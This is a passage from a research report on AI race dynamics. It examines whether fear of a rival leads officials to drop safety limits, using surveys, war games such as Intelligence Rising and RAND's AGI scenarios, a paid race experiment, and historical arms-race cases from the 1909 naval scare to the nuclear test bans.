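*Governing Artificial Intelligence* offers the closest comparison. It singles out respondents who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. They also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. They were more in favor than others of having governments, not companies, make the rules, and did not differ on whether those rules should be national or international. Across the whole sample of 14,239 people, support for regulating AI in general rose with education and income. Better-off people therefore seem to want more regulation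 but less emphasis on safety within it.

Evidence from well-paid managers is only indirect evidence about government decision makers, but the practitioners' answers point in the same direction. In Gallup's 2025 survey, Americans chose safety rules over speed by 80% to 9%. Among the security practitioners who took a side, just over half put safety first. Part of that gap comes from the questions, because 38% of practitioners chose a "balanced" option, and some might have chosen safety if forced to pick. Still, a study of ordinary citizens would probably overstate how many officials put safety ahead of speed.

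Public polling could understate how firmly officials hold their views. In the Gallup poll reported by Axios, public support for building AI weapons rose by 14 points when other countries were building them, but the officers Lushenko surveyed did not change their ratings when the other country changed. Because the two studies used different questions, the comparison gives a reason to expect smaller effects among officers but does not measure them.

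Officials also answer surveys as individuals but make decisions on behalf of institutions. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably an AI does what people intend). Only 29% of respondents to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey leaned toward speed. The people who wrote the strategy may think differently from those who answered the survey, or the same person may take a harder line when speaking for a department than in a confidential questionnaire, where there is no rival to respond to and no superior to persuade.

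## War games and simulated AI races

War games put participants under some of the pressure that a questionnaire lacks. Players take roles in an imaginary crisis, get limited information and have to agree on what their side will do. In an interview with The Record, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs such games, compared them to a National Security Council meeting.

A group's decision can differ from what its members would choose alone. In one of Schneider's games, a player acting as head of government pushed to use nuclear weapons, and the rest of the team impeached them. A survey would have recorded that player's hawkish answer but missed the team's response to it.

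### A rival who can disable your nuclear weapons

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer describe a game that 580 people played in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half of the players had at least 15 years' professional experience, and 27% had worked in government.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

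The researchers randomly varied across teams whether the players, their neighbour, both or neither had a cyber weapon that could stop the other side from launching its nuclear weapons. News that the neighbour has such a weapon is alarming information about a rival, because it means the team's own deterrent may not work.

| Who had the cyber weapon | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
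|---|---|---|
| Only the players | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

No team struck first when only its neighbour had the cyber weapon, although many scholars had expected vulnerable teams to do so before they lost the ability to strike at all. On those teams, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said their weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would launch, so part of this restraint came from doubt rather than principle.

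Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, but all of them had the cyber weapon, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The differences in nuclear alerts in the first scenario are less reliable, because the gap between 41% and 28% is about four teams and could easily be due to chance.

The players trusted their own cyber weapon more than they feared the neighbour's, although the briefings described both in almost the same cautious words. In the second scenario, when only one team had the weapon, that team used it 82% of the time. More than 30% of the teams without the weapon still included it in their plans. The teams that believed they had an advantage took the greatest risks in this game, whereas warnings about a race usually stress the danger of falling behind.

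Vulnerable teams did give up a different safeguard. To make sure they could retaliate, many let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate launches. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate even if the neighbour only hacked the command system. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

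In these plans, a rival's capability led people to give up a safety constraint, central human control over their own nuclear weapons, while keeping to the norm against using the weapons first. A study that measured only nuclear use would have found no erosion. The plans also suggest that answers to a calm questionnaire may overstate how firm a limit is. Most of the security practitioners in the 2026 survey opposed AI control of nuclear command systems, but nobody had told them that an enemy could switch off their deterrent.

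The teams had no live opponent, and nobody worked out the consequences of their plans, so a team that automated its launch system never had to deal with a false alarm.

### Playing out an AI race

In Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of advanced AI, players face opponents who respond to their moves. A group of academics has been refining the game since 2019. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A session takes four to five hours and uses cards and dice.

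In a 2024 paper, the game's developers reported that the company teams generally end up racing each other. The teams stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. A survey would count such a company as a supporter of safety, because surveys record what people say to outsiders.

In the game, government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. Formal models of AI races mostly leave out this response, letting a laggard only cut corners or wait. American companies and the US government often clash over autonomous weapons in the game but reach agreements on policy or resources.

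Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that safety can sometimes remain a priority if players treat it as part of national security. That supports the idea that officials who fear a rival may still keep their safety tests. He also said that the race depends heavily on who holds power in the United States. If so, the same news about China could weaken safety rules under one president but not another.

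The moderator has a lot of influence over a game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A moderator who thought that export controls buy time for safety work might have announced a different consequence, which would have changed the race the players faced.

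The developers based their conclusions on what facilitators noticed over many sessions, without a comparison group. Gruetzemacher also hoped to have members of the Trump administration play so that they would see the need for coordination on AI. It is weak evidence for a conclusion that players reach it in a game whose creators hoped they would.

### Officials and the Chinese moonshot

RAND, an American research organisation, has run shorter exercises with people closer to power, drawn from government, research and the technology industry. The players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. According to Girven, RAND had held 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios by October 2025, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. That is an average of 13 or 14 players per session.

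*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario that bears closely on this report's question. Players learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for government support.

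Every player received the same alarming news, but their recommendations differed. Those who thought falling behind China was a bigger danger than the threat AI posed to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China on a mutual limit.

RAND did not run the scenario without the Chinese programme, so the effect of that news on the players is unknown. It may have made all of them somewhat keener to race, including those who still preferred an agreement. It may also have had no effect, if each player recommended what they had favoured before they arrived.

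Players who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This fits models in which cutting corners becomes more tempting when a small lead decides the race. It also suggests that legal and procedural limits may be the first that officials abandon, since they can skip a review without deciding that the technology is safe.

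Players also often wanted to relax energy regulations, which would remove a legal obstacle to building AI but not a constraint on AI itself.

The players also discussed whether the Chinese timetable was technically believable, and they wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly. A respondent who reads one paragraph in a survey experiment cannot discuss it with anyone.

Other exercises have begun with an accident or misuse instead of a rival's progress:

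- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe ten sessions with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.
- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a third report from the series, cover four sessions on a crisis in which people lose control of AI.
- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report sessions with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France.
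- CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full day of scenarios that the Canadian think tank ran with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025.

These exercises show that researchers can get senior officials to take part, which surveys of legislators have mostly failed to do. RAND could turn its format into an experiment by telling half of the groups that China is a year from the goal and the other half that it is ten years away. Because each group reaches its decision together, the number of groups matters more than the number of players. Even if RAND had used all 52 sessions for this test, it would have had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect, such as a drop from 70% to 30% in the share of groups that kept a safety rule.

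### Paid players choosing between safe and fast

Laboratory games are cheaper to repeat than war games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on an online game that 340 people completed for money. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the other player did.

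The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong even in the 90% group. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player has a 10% chance of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an average of about 99 points. The other player gets fewer than nine.

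The researchers predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. A group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, did choose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two.

The clearest of the other patterns was that players copied each other. After an opponent had chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same roughly doubled, so someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about two-thirds of the time.

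The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, though in one version of the analysis this result could be due to chance. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were no more likely to choose it again than those who were ahead.

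Copying an opponent's unsafe move is closer to reciprocity than to race reasoning, so the game gives better evidence for reciprocity. If real companies behave the same way, evidence that a rival has dropped its safety tests would do more damage to safety than evidence that its model is better. A way to check that the rival still runs its tests would then help. But the players in each pair influenced each other throughout, so the analysis can't cleanly separate cause from effect.

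The experiment can't show whether competition itself made players act less safely, because every pair competed for the same prize. A comparison group that earned the same points without a prize for finishing first would have tested this. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI accident could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Some people would be more careful with other people's lives than with their own money, but a company that wouldn't suffer all the harm from an accident might be less careful.

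### What the games build in

| Exercise | Players | Opponents who respond | What the researchers varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues' crisis game | 580 people, over half of them senior professionals | No | Which side had the cyber weapon |
| Intelligence Rising | Mixed groups, including former officials | Yes | Nothing |
| RAND's Chinese moonshot | Policymakers, researchers and industry leaders | No | Nothing |
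| Online race game | 340 paid participants | Yes | The maximum risk |

None of these exercises randomly varied how close the rival was. Intelligence Rising puts players on rival teams, the RAND scenario opens with a Chinese programme, and the online game awards a prize for finishing first. When players race, they may only be responding to how the game is set up. Differences between players in the same game are more informative, such as the split between RAND's players over an agreement with China.

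Players could be bolder than real leaders because nobody dies in a game. Schneider and colleagues argue that long, detailed games can feel real, and cite the strategist Thomas Schelling's account of players who came to see a game as something that could happen. The teams in their own games were cautious, and 91% avoided nuclear weapons even after an invasion. Players who know that colleagues and researchers are watching may also behave better than they would in a secret meeting.

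A game also leaves out people who would gain or lose from a real decision, such as contractors, voters and the engineers whose tests are under threat. Real safety rules often weaken over months, through a series of waivers and shortened tests that each look minor at the time, but a two-hour game has room for only one or two big decisions.

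## Decisions to build when a rival seemed ahead, 1909 to 1961

Real decisions involve the contractors, voters and budgets that a war game leaves out. Governments have also released many of the letters, diaries and secret memos in which officials explained their decisions, so historians can compare officials' public statements with what they told each other.

Famous arms decisions are a biased sample, though, because historians write much more about the battleships and bombs that governments built than about the alarming reports that ministers read and did not act on. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work on early nuclear history Hatz reviewed, warn about learning from a single case and about biases in the surviving record. The famous decisions can show how fear of a rival came to outweigh a limit, but not how often this happens.

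These decisions are easier to compare if we ask what the decision makers believed about the rival, whether that belief was true, which limit was at stake, and what happened to that limit.

### The British naval scare of 1909

Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. It expected to have 18 dreadnoughts, the newest type, by spring 1912, and Germany to have 13. In late 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, received reports that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of its published timetable. If those ships were also finished early, Germany would have 17 by that spring and might have 21. It turned out to have ten, according to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*.

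The limit at stake was on spending. The Liberal government had promised thrift and social reform, and in 1908 it had ordered only two dreadnoughts. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had put Reginald McKenna in charge of the navy, expecting him to be sceptical of the admirals' demands. Instead, McKenna called for six ships and then eight, and was prepared to resign over it. The navy's most senior admirals also threatened to resign. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill led the cabinet's opposition to the larger orders.

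McKenna told Parliament in March 1909 that the government had pledged to cut spending but that other powers set the limits of the British navy, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. The naval budget rose by £2.8 million, according to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*. The government planned to build four dreadnoughts immediately and four more if the fears about Germany proved justified. Crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Britain built all eight.

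#### Accurate reports and a wrong conclusion

Much of what the Admiralty had heard was right. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted to the German parliament that he had promised contracts for two ships months early. He said he did it to get a better price, and that one yard had started work early to avoid laying off workers. But British visitors saw the excellent shipyards and not the building delays, and the British wrongly assumed that an early start meant an early finish. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months for a large ship, partly because the combine that made nearly all the navy's armour plate delivered it late.

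The Admiralty had also heard the harmless explanation. Philip Dumas, the naval attaché in Berlin, recalled telling Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, in August 1908 that the Germans were starting early to keep men in work during a slump. Fisher passed a similar report to McKenna ten days later. More reports followed, some of them about unusually large German purchases of nickel, which is used in armour. By the new year the Admiralty saw the early start as evidence of a secret attempt to overtake Britain. The new information and the new interpretation arrived together, so the records can't show how much each contributed.

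Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that what mattered was what the Germans could do when the need arose, not what they said they had done or intended to do. This is a plain example of race reasoning, in which no assurance from the rival is enough. According to another press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, Asquith told Parliament that Germany had declared it would not speed up its programme further, but added that this was not a pledge.

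#### Whether the Admiralty believed it

Historians disagree about whether the admirals were frightened or opportunistic. Nicholas Lambert has argued that the Admiralty before 1914 exploited public fear of Germany to win larger budgets, and A. J. A. Morris has argued that the scare rested on "assumption and suspicion". In reply, Seligmann cites documents that were not written for the public. In a private letter, one admiral gave a colleague the figures of 17 and 21, and in 1913 the navy's internal handbook still presented the early German contracts as fact.

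That evidence is persuasive about sincerity, but it doesn't show that the reports changed everyone's mind. The junior admirals had fought for a bigger budget in December 1907, before the rumours began, so the German news supported a demand they had already made. McKenna had spent his career opposing such demands, so his reversal is the best evidence in this case that information about a rival can change the mind of someone who favoured the limit.

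Arms makers also had an interest in the scare. Arming All Sides gives much of the credit for the larger programme to H. H. Mulliner, the manager of a British gun works, who met ministers ten days before they published the new budget. Seligmann shows that the Admiralty distrusted Mulliner because he stood to profit, and already had most of his information. It relied more on its attaché and on Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who walked onto the ice in front of a closed shipyard in Danzig and saw a battleship's keel. But Dawson was a senior manager at Vickers, which also built guns and ships for the navy.

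#### Agreed limits, with different rivals

Limits on battleships came 13 years later, in the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their largest warships and, with a few exceptions, agreed to build no new ones for ten years. The shares for Britain, the United States and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. Britain thus accepted equality with the United States, although it had once insisted on outnumbering its next two rivals combined.

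The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted a new and expensive building race among the three largest navies, which shows that racing countries can agree on a mutual limit. Agreement was easier because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The treaty played no part in ending the earlier race with Germany that had caused the panic of 1909. That race was over by 1922 because Germany had lost the war and most of its fleet.

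### The German atomic bomb

The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a false fear about Hitler's aims had spurred President Roosevelt's decision in 1941 to give the bomb top priority. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence team that followed the Allied armies across Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was still at an early stage.

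No rule or treaty barred the bomb, so the limit in this case was the scientists' own reluctance to make it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* quotes the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat as writing that he found it abhorrent to think of using his knowledge to make such a weapon. Fear of a German bomb overcame that reluctance. In an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he said that he had doubted early on whether the Germans could succeed but had stayed in case they found a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up long before, he resigned and returned to England.

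Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat wrote in a 1985 article, "Leaving the bomb project", that many of the others stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. He said some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others agreed with him but feared for their careers.

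Fewer people left the bomb project when the German threat disappeared than would be expected if that threat had been the only reason for building the bomb. This fits a pattern in which fear of a rival starts a programme and other motives keep it going. One of those motives was a new rival. The Independent reports that Rotblat heard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

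The evidence is weaker than the story suggests, because it rests on one man's memories and his account of his colleagues. Some of them may not have known how far behind the Germans were, and anyone who disapproved would have found it hard to leave a secret wartime project. Fear of Germany also led to an attempt at restraint before the project began, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research on nuclear fission. Grace, whose work Hatz reviews, found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success.

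### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Truman told the public in September. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to "get ahead" by building a hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet knew how to make such a bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to ignite hydrogen fuel and could be made more powerful without limit by adding more fuel.

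#### Two kinds of restraint

The commission asked its scientific advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The eight who attended the meeting at the end of October all opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what to offer instead. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did, hoping to set an example and limit the destructiveness of war.

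Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, proposed a mutual limit in which all nations would be invited to pledge not to build such weapons, and the commitment would depend on the Soviet reply. They thought instruments could probably detect a test from outside the country conducting it, so the pledge could work without inspectors.

In response to the argument about the rival, the six wrote that the Soviet Union was far from certain to succeed within a decade and that an American programme would not deter it from trying. If it did succeed and used the weapon, they wrote, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with the new weapon.

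None of the eight opposed nuclear weapons as such. In the same report, they recommended more atomic weapons for battlefield use and a study of how to produce more nuclear material.

#### The same facts, opposite advice

In November, the five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission sent Truman *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), which began with the technical points on which they all agreed. They thought that the Soviet Union could probably build a hydrogen bomb in about the same time as the United States, that by 1956 such bombs might not add much to the area the United States could destroy in retaliation, and that American instruments should detect the first Soviet test.

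They then split three to two. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against building the bomb at that time. Smyth argued that a decision not to build was easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controls, then build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean thought renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and alarm western Europe.

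This case comes as close as the historical record does to separating information about a rival from its interpretation. All five commissioners accepted the same estimate of Soviet ability but disagreed about what a Soviet lead would mean. However, their interpretations were not randomly assigned. Strauss had asked for the bomb before the commissioners drew up their list, so his interpretation may have followed from what he already wanted.

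Nine days after Truman sent the secretary of state the commissioners' memo, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the American armed forces, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have a hydrogen bomb. They also said that a decision by the United States alone not to build the bomb would not stop others from doing so, and that the military case decisively outweighed any moral objections.

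#### Truman's choice

Truman had asked Lilienthal, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer but could not see why American restraint would lead the Soviet Union to hold back. On 31 January 1950 the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. By Bundy's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, was told that they could and replied, "In that case, we have no choice."

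Information about the rival does not seem to have settled the matter, despite Truman's question. Bundy found that Truman had told Acheson by 19 January that he agreed with the Joint Chiefs, and Oxford University Press likewise reports that he had made up his mind before the meeting. The commissioners had also told him two months earlier that the Russians could probably do it, though a majority of them still advised against building.

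Truman also faced domestic pressure to build the hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent him a 5,000-word brief and hinted at trouble in Congress if he refused. Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into the decision, although History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* doubts that he was ever likely to decide otherwise. He also wanted to decide before a public debate began. Secrecy helped the bomb's supporters, because the scientists who opposed the bomb kept quiet while its supporters lobbied.

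The fear of a Soviet bomb was justified, unlike the forecasts of 1909. Bundy found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated, and they first tested a thermonuclear device less than a year after the American test of November 1952. But Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically right. In *The Advisors*, he calculated that the Americans could have waited for the first Soviet test and still caught up in time, protected in the meantime by their much larger atomic stockpile.

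Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought that no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviet Union had built the hydrogen bomb first. On that view, Soviet competition and domestic politics worked together, because voters would have punished Truman for falling behind.

Bundy's main criticism was that Truman had heard only two options, renouncing the bomb alone or building it quickly. Nobody proposed to him a mutual ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which would have followed from Fermi and Rabi's idea. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted, but the case shows that a mutual limit can fail because nobody proposes it, even when several advisers would have preferred it. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman left such a limit as a distant goal, with work on the bomb to continue until countries agreed on a satisfactory plan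 for international control of atomic energy.

#### What happened to an opponent

In 1954 the government held hearings on whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges. Gordon Gray, who chaired the hearings, dismissed that charge. But he also wrote that advisers on such matters should be convinced the country needed the strongest possible offensive capabilities. Bundy pointed out that President Eisenhower would have failed that test.

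A race framing can therefore weaken support for limits among advisers without changing anyone's mind, if people who favour limits lose their jobs or their access. A survey of the remaining advisers would find little support for limits, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the framing had changed advisers' minds.

### The missile gap

The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in October 1957 could also carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence agencies then forecast how many of these intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have. The figures in the first three rows come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and those in the last row come from Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

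| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at the time |
| Later research | 4 |

Howard Stoertz, who wrote the CIA's review, blamed Soviet secrecy and the shock of Sputnik. American analysts could watch missile tests but not factories or most possible missile sites. They reasoned that the Soviet Union might have missiles they had not detected, and they assumed that Soviet leaders would build as many as they could. The Soviet Union had instead decided to wait for a less cumbersome missile.

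Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on estimates, drafted a briefing in February 1961 that called the evidence on missile numbers "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt obliged to give them because the missile was so dangerous. As a result, they produced figures that sounded more certain than they were. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer to the truth about intercontinental missiles because they started from different assumptions.

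#### Who gained from the higher figures

The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, often argued that the estimates of Soviet forces were too low, while the Army, which competed with it for money, often argued that they were too high. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) used new intelligence to cut the estimated Soviet total to between 10 and 25, but it records that the Air Force's intelligence chief still thought the Soviet Union had about 50. He expected about 250 by mid-1963, while the other agencies expected 75 to 125.

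The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* argues that alarm over Sputnik also served the Democrats who hoped to become president in 1960, and that John F. Kennedy consistently misrepresented the trend. Day rejects the common story that Kennedy did not learn the truth until he took office. Soviet propaganda also encouraged the mistaken belief in a missile gap by building up an image of great missile strength.

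In Stoertz's view, the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, because the agencies did not publish them or compare Soviet forces with American ones. Others made that comparison, often using selected figures. The high estimates were an honest mistake, but they gave Kennedy more to quote, and without an election the dispute over them might have stayed among analysts.

#### How Eisenhower held out

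The limit at stake was again on spending. In November 1957 a committee that Eisenhower had set up delivered the secret Gaither Report, which called for many more missiles and a national programme of fallout shelters. He sped up some missile programmes but turned down most of the report's other proposals. Critics called him complacent. Historians have mostly endorsed his refusal to take drastic action but faulted him for not persuading the public to trust his judgement. In 1958, during the scare, he also joined the Soviet Union in suspending nuclear tests.

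Eisenhower is the clearest example here of a leader who heard that a rival was ahead and kept much of his restraint, but his position was unusual. He had seen photographs from U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union that his critics had not. He had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, so he was hard to portray as ignorant of war. He was also in his second term, so he could not run again.

Eisenhower's restraint did not last beyond his presidency. US intelligence corrected its estimate of Soviet missiles in September 1961, eight months after Kennedy took office, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the following years. As with the atomic bomb, alarming reports about a rival had encouraged the programme, and it continued after more reassuring ones arrived.

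### How far the cases carry over to AI

In all four cases, the limit concerned whether to build a weapon or how many to build. None involved a decision to shorten a safety test because a rival was close, which is the behaviour that formal models of AI races predict. The cases are therefore better evidence about support for building than about support for safety constraints. The hydrogen bomb case is closest to the AI debate, because advisers were deciding whether anyone should develop a dangerous technology that nobody yet had.

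Hatz lists several differences between nuclear weapons and AI that scholars commonly cite, some of which could make a race argument harder to correct. Spy satellites could find missile sites, but software leaves much less to photograph. Anyone can test an AI model that a company has released, so errors about released models should not last four years, though errors about models that a company or government keeps to itself might. AI also develops faster than battleships did. A cabinet worried about dreadnoughts due in three years had months to argue, while a lead in AI may shrink or grow before officials finish checking a claim about it.

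Private companies play a much larger role in AI than they did in these earlier races. In 1909 arms makers passed on rumours about Germany, but ministers decided how many ships to build. The head of an AI company can both warn of a rival's progress and decide how much testing the company's own model gets. The atomic bombing of Japan also gave governments a shared picture of the danger of nuclear weapons, and there is no such agreement about AI.

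Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because failures also offer lessons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If the country leading in AI proposes a mutual limit, its rivals may likewise suspect it of trying to lock in its lead, however its leaders describe the competition.

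The choice of analogy also affects how people see the problem. People who call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the wartime atomic bomb programme, usually have in mind its speed and success. The programme was also a race against Germany, which had already given up trying to build a bomb.

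## Nuclear testing limits and weapon safety devices

The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted limits during their arms race. They stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years, resumed, and then signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere. In the same years, American engineers put locks on weapons that crews were supposed to be able to fire at short notice.

### The pause of 1958

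The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Bravo, an American test in the Pacific in 1954, alarmed the public most. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that tests harmed anyone's health, though its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. In 2001 American government researchers tentatively linked fallout from the 1950s to more than 11,000 deaths.

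President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, but his advisers disagreed about how that would affect the arms race. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb and now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the United States needed tests to stay ahead. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe also wanted the United States to stay ahead, but reported in March 1958 that a test ban would preserve important American advantages. It expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year.

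That month the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put Eisenhower under pressure to respond. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Strauss had objected two days earlier, and Eisenhower had answered that the commission's position offered only an endless arms race. All three countries held last-minute tests before talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

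### Earthquakes, inspectors and the end of the pause

The talks stalled over inspections. Instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three.

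Those figures imply about 100 unexplained tremors a year. If inspectors had picked among them at random and always recognised a test site, 20 inspections would have given them a 20% chance of catching a single secret test and a 68% chance of catching at least one of five. With three inspections, the chances would have been 3% and 14%. Some American officials thought modest odds were enough to deter cheating, but conservative Republican senators wanted an ironclad system.

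In late 1958 US Air Force analysts made the problem look worse by mistakenly raising their estimate of how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had to a figure that was much too high. The work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. If the true number of tremors had been 50, the same 20 inspections would have covered 40% of them.

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". He may have refused inspections to hide how far behind it was, though his refusal looked like preparation for cheating.

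The Pentagon constantly pressed to resume nuclear testing, and Khrushchev faced similar pressure from his armed forces. Khrushchev resumed tests first, on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin. President Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later but waited until spring 1962 to test in the atmosphere. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Kennedy's decision to resume nuclear testing fits reciprocity, since the Soviet Union had broken the pause first. But he was already under pressure to resume, so it is impossible to know how long he would otherwise have continued the pause.

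### What the Joint Chiefs wanted in return

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 renewed interest in a nuclear test ban. Kennedy also hoped a ban would make it harder for China and other countries to get nuclear weapons.

The American military still opposed a complete ban. In an April memo, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) argued that the Soviet Union already led in very large weapons and could develop small ones in secret tests too weak for American instruments to detect, while the United States obeyed the ban. They rejected any treaty that did not allow the United States to test below the detection threshold.

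In July American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow settled on a narrower treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Chiefs had expected that only the Soviet Union would test underground, in secret. The treaty met their objection by letting both sides test there openly.

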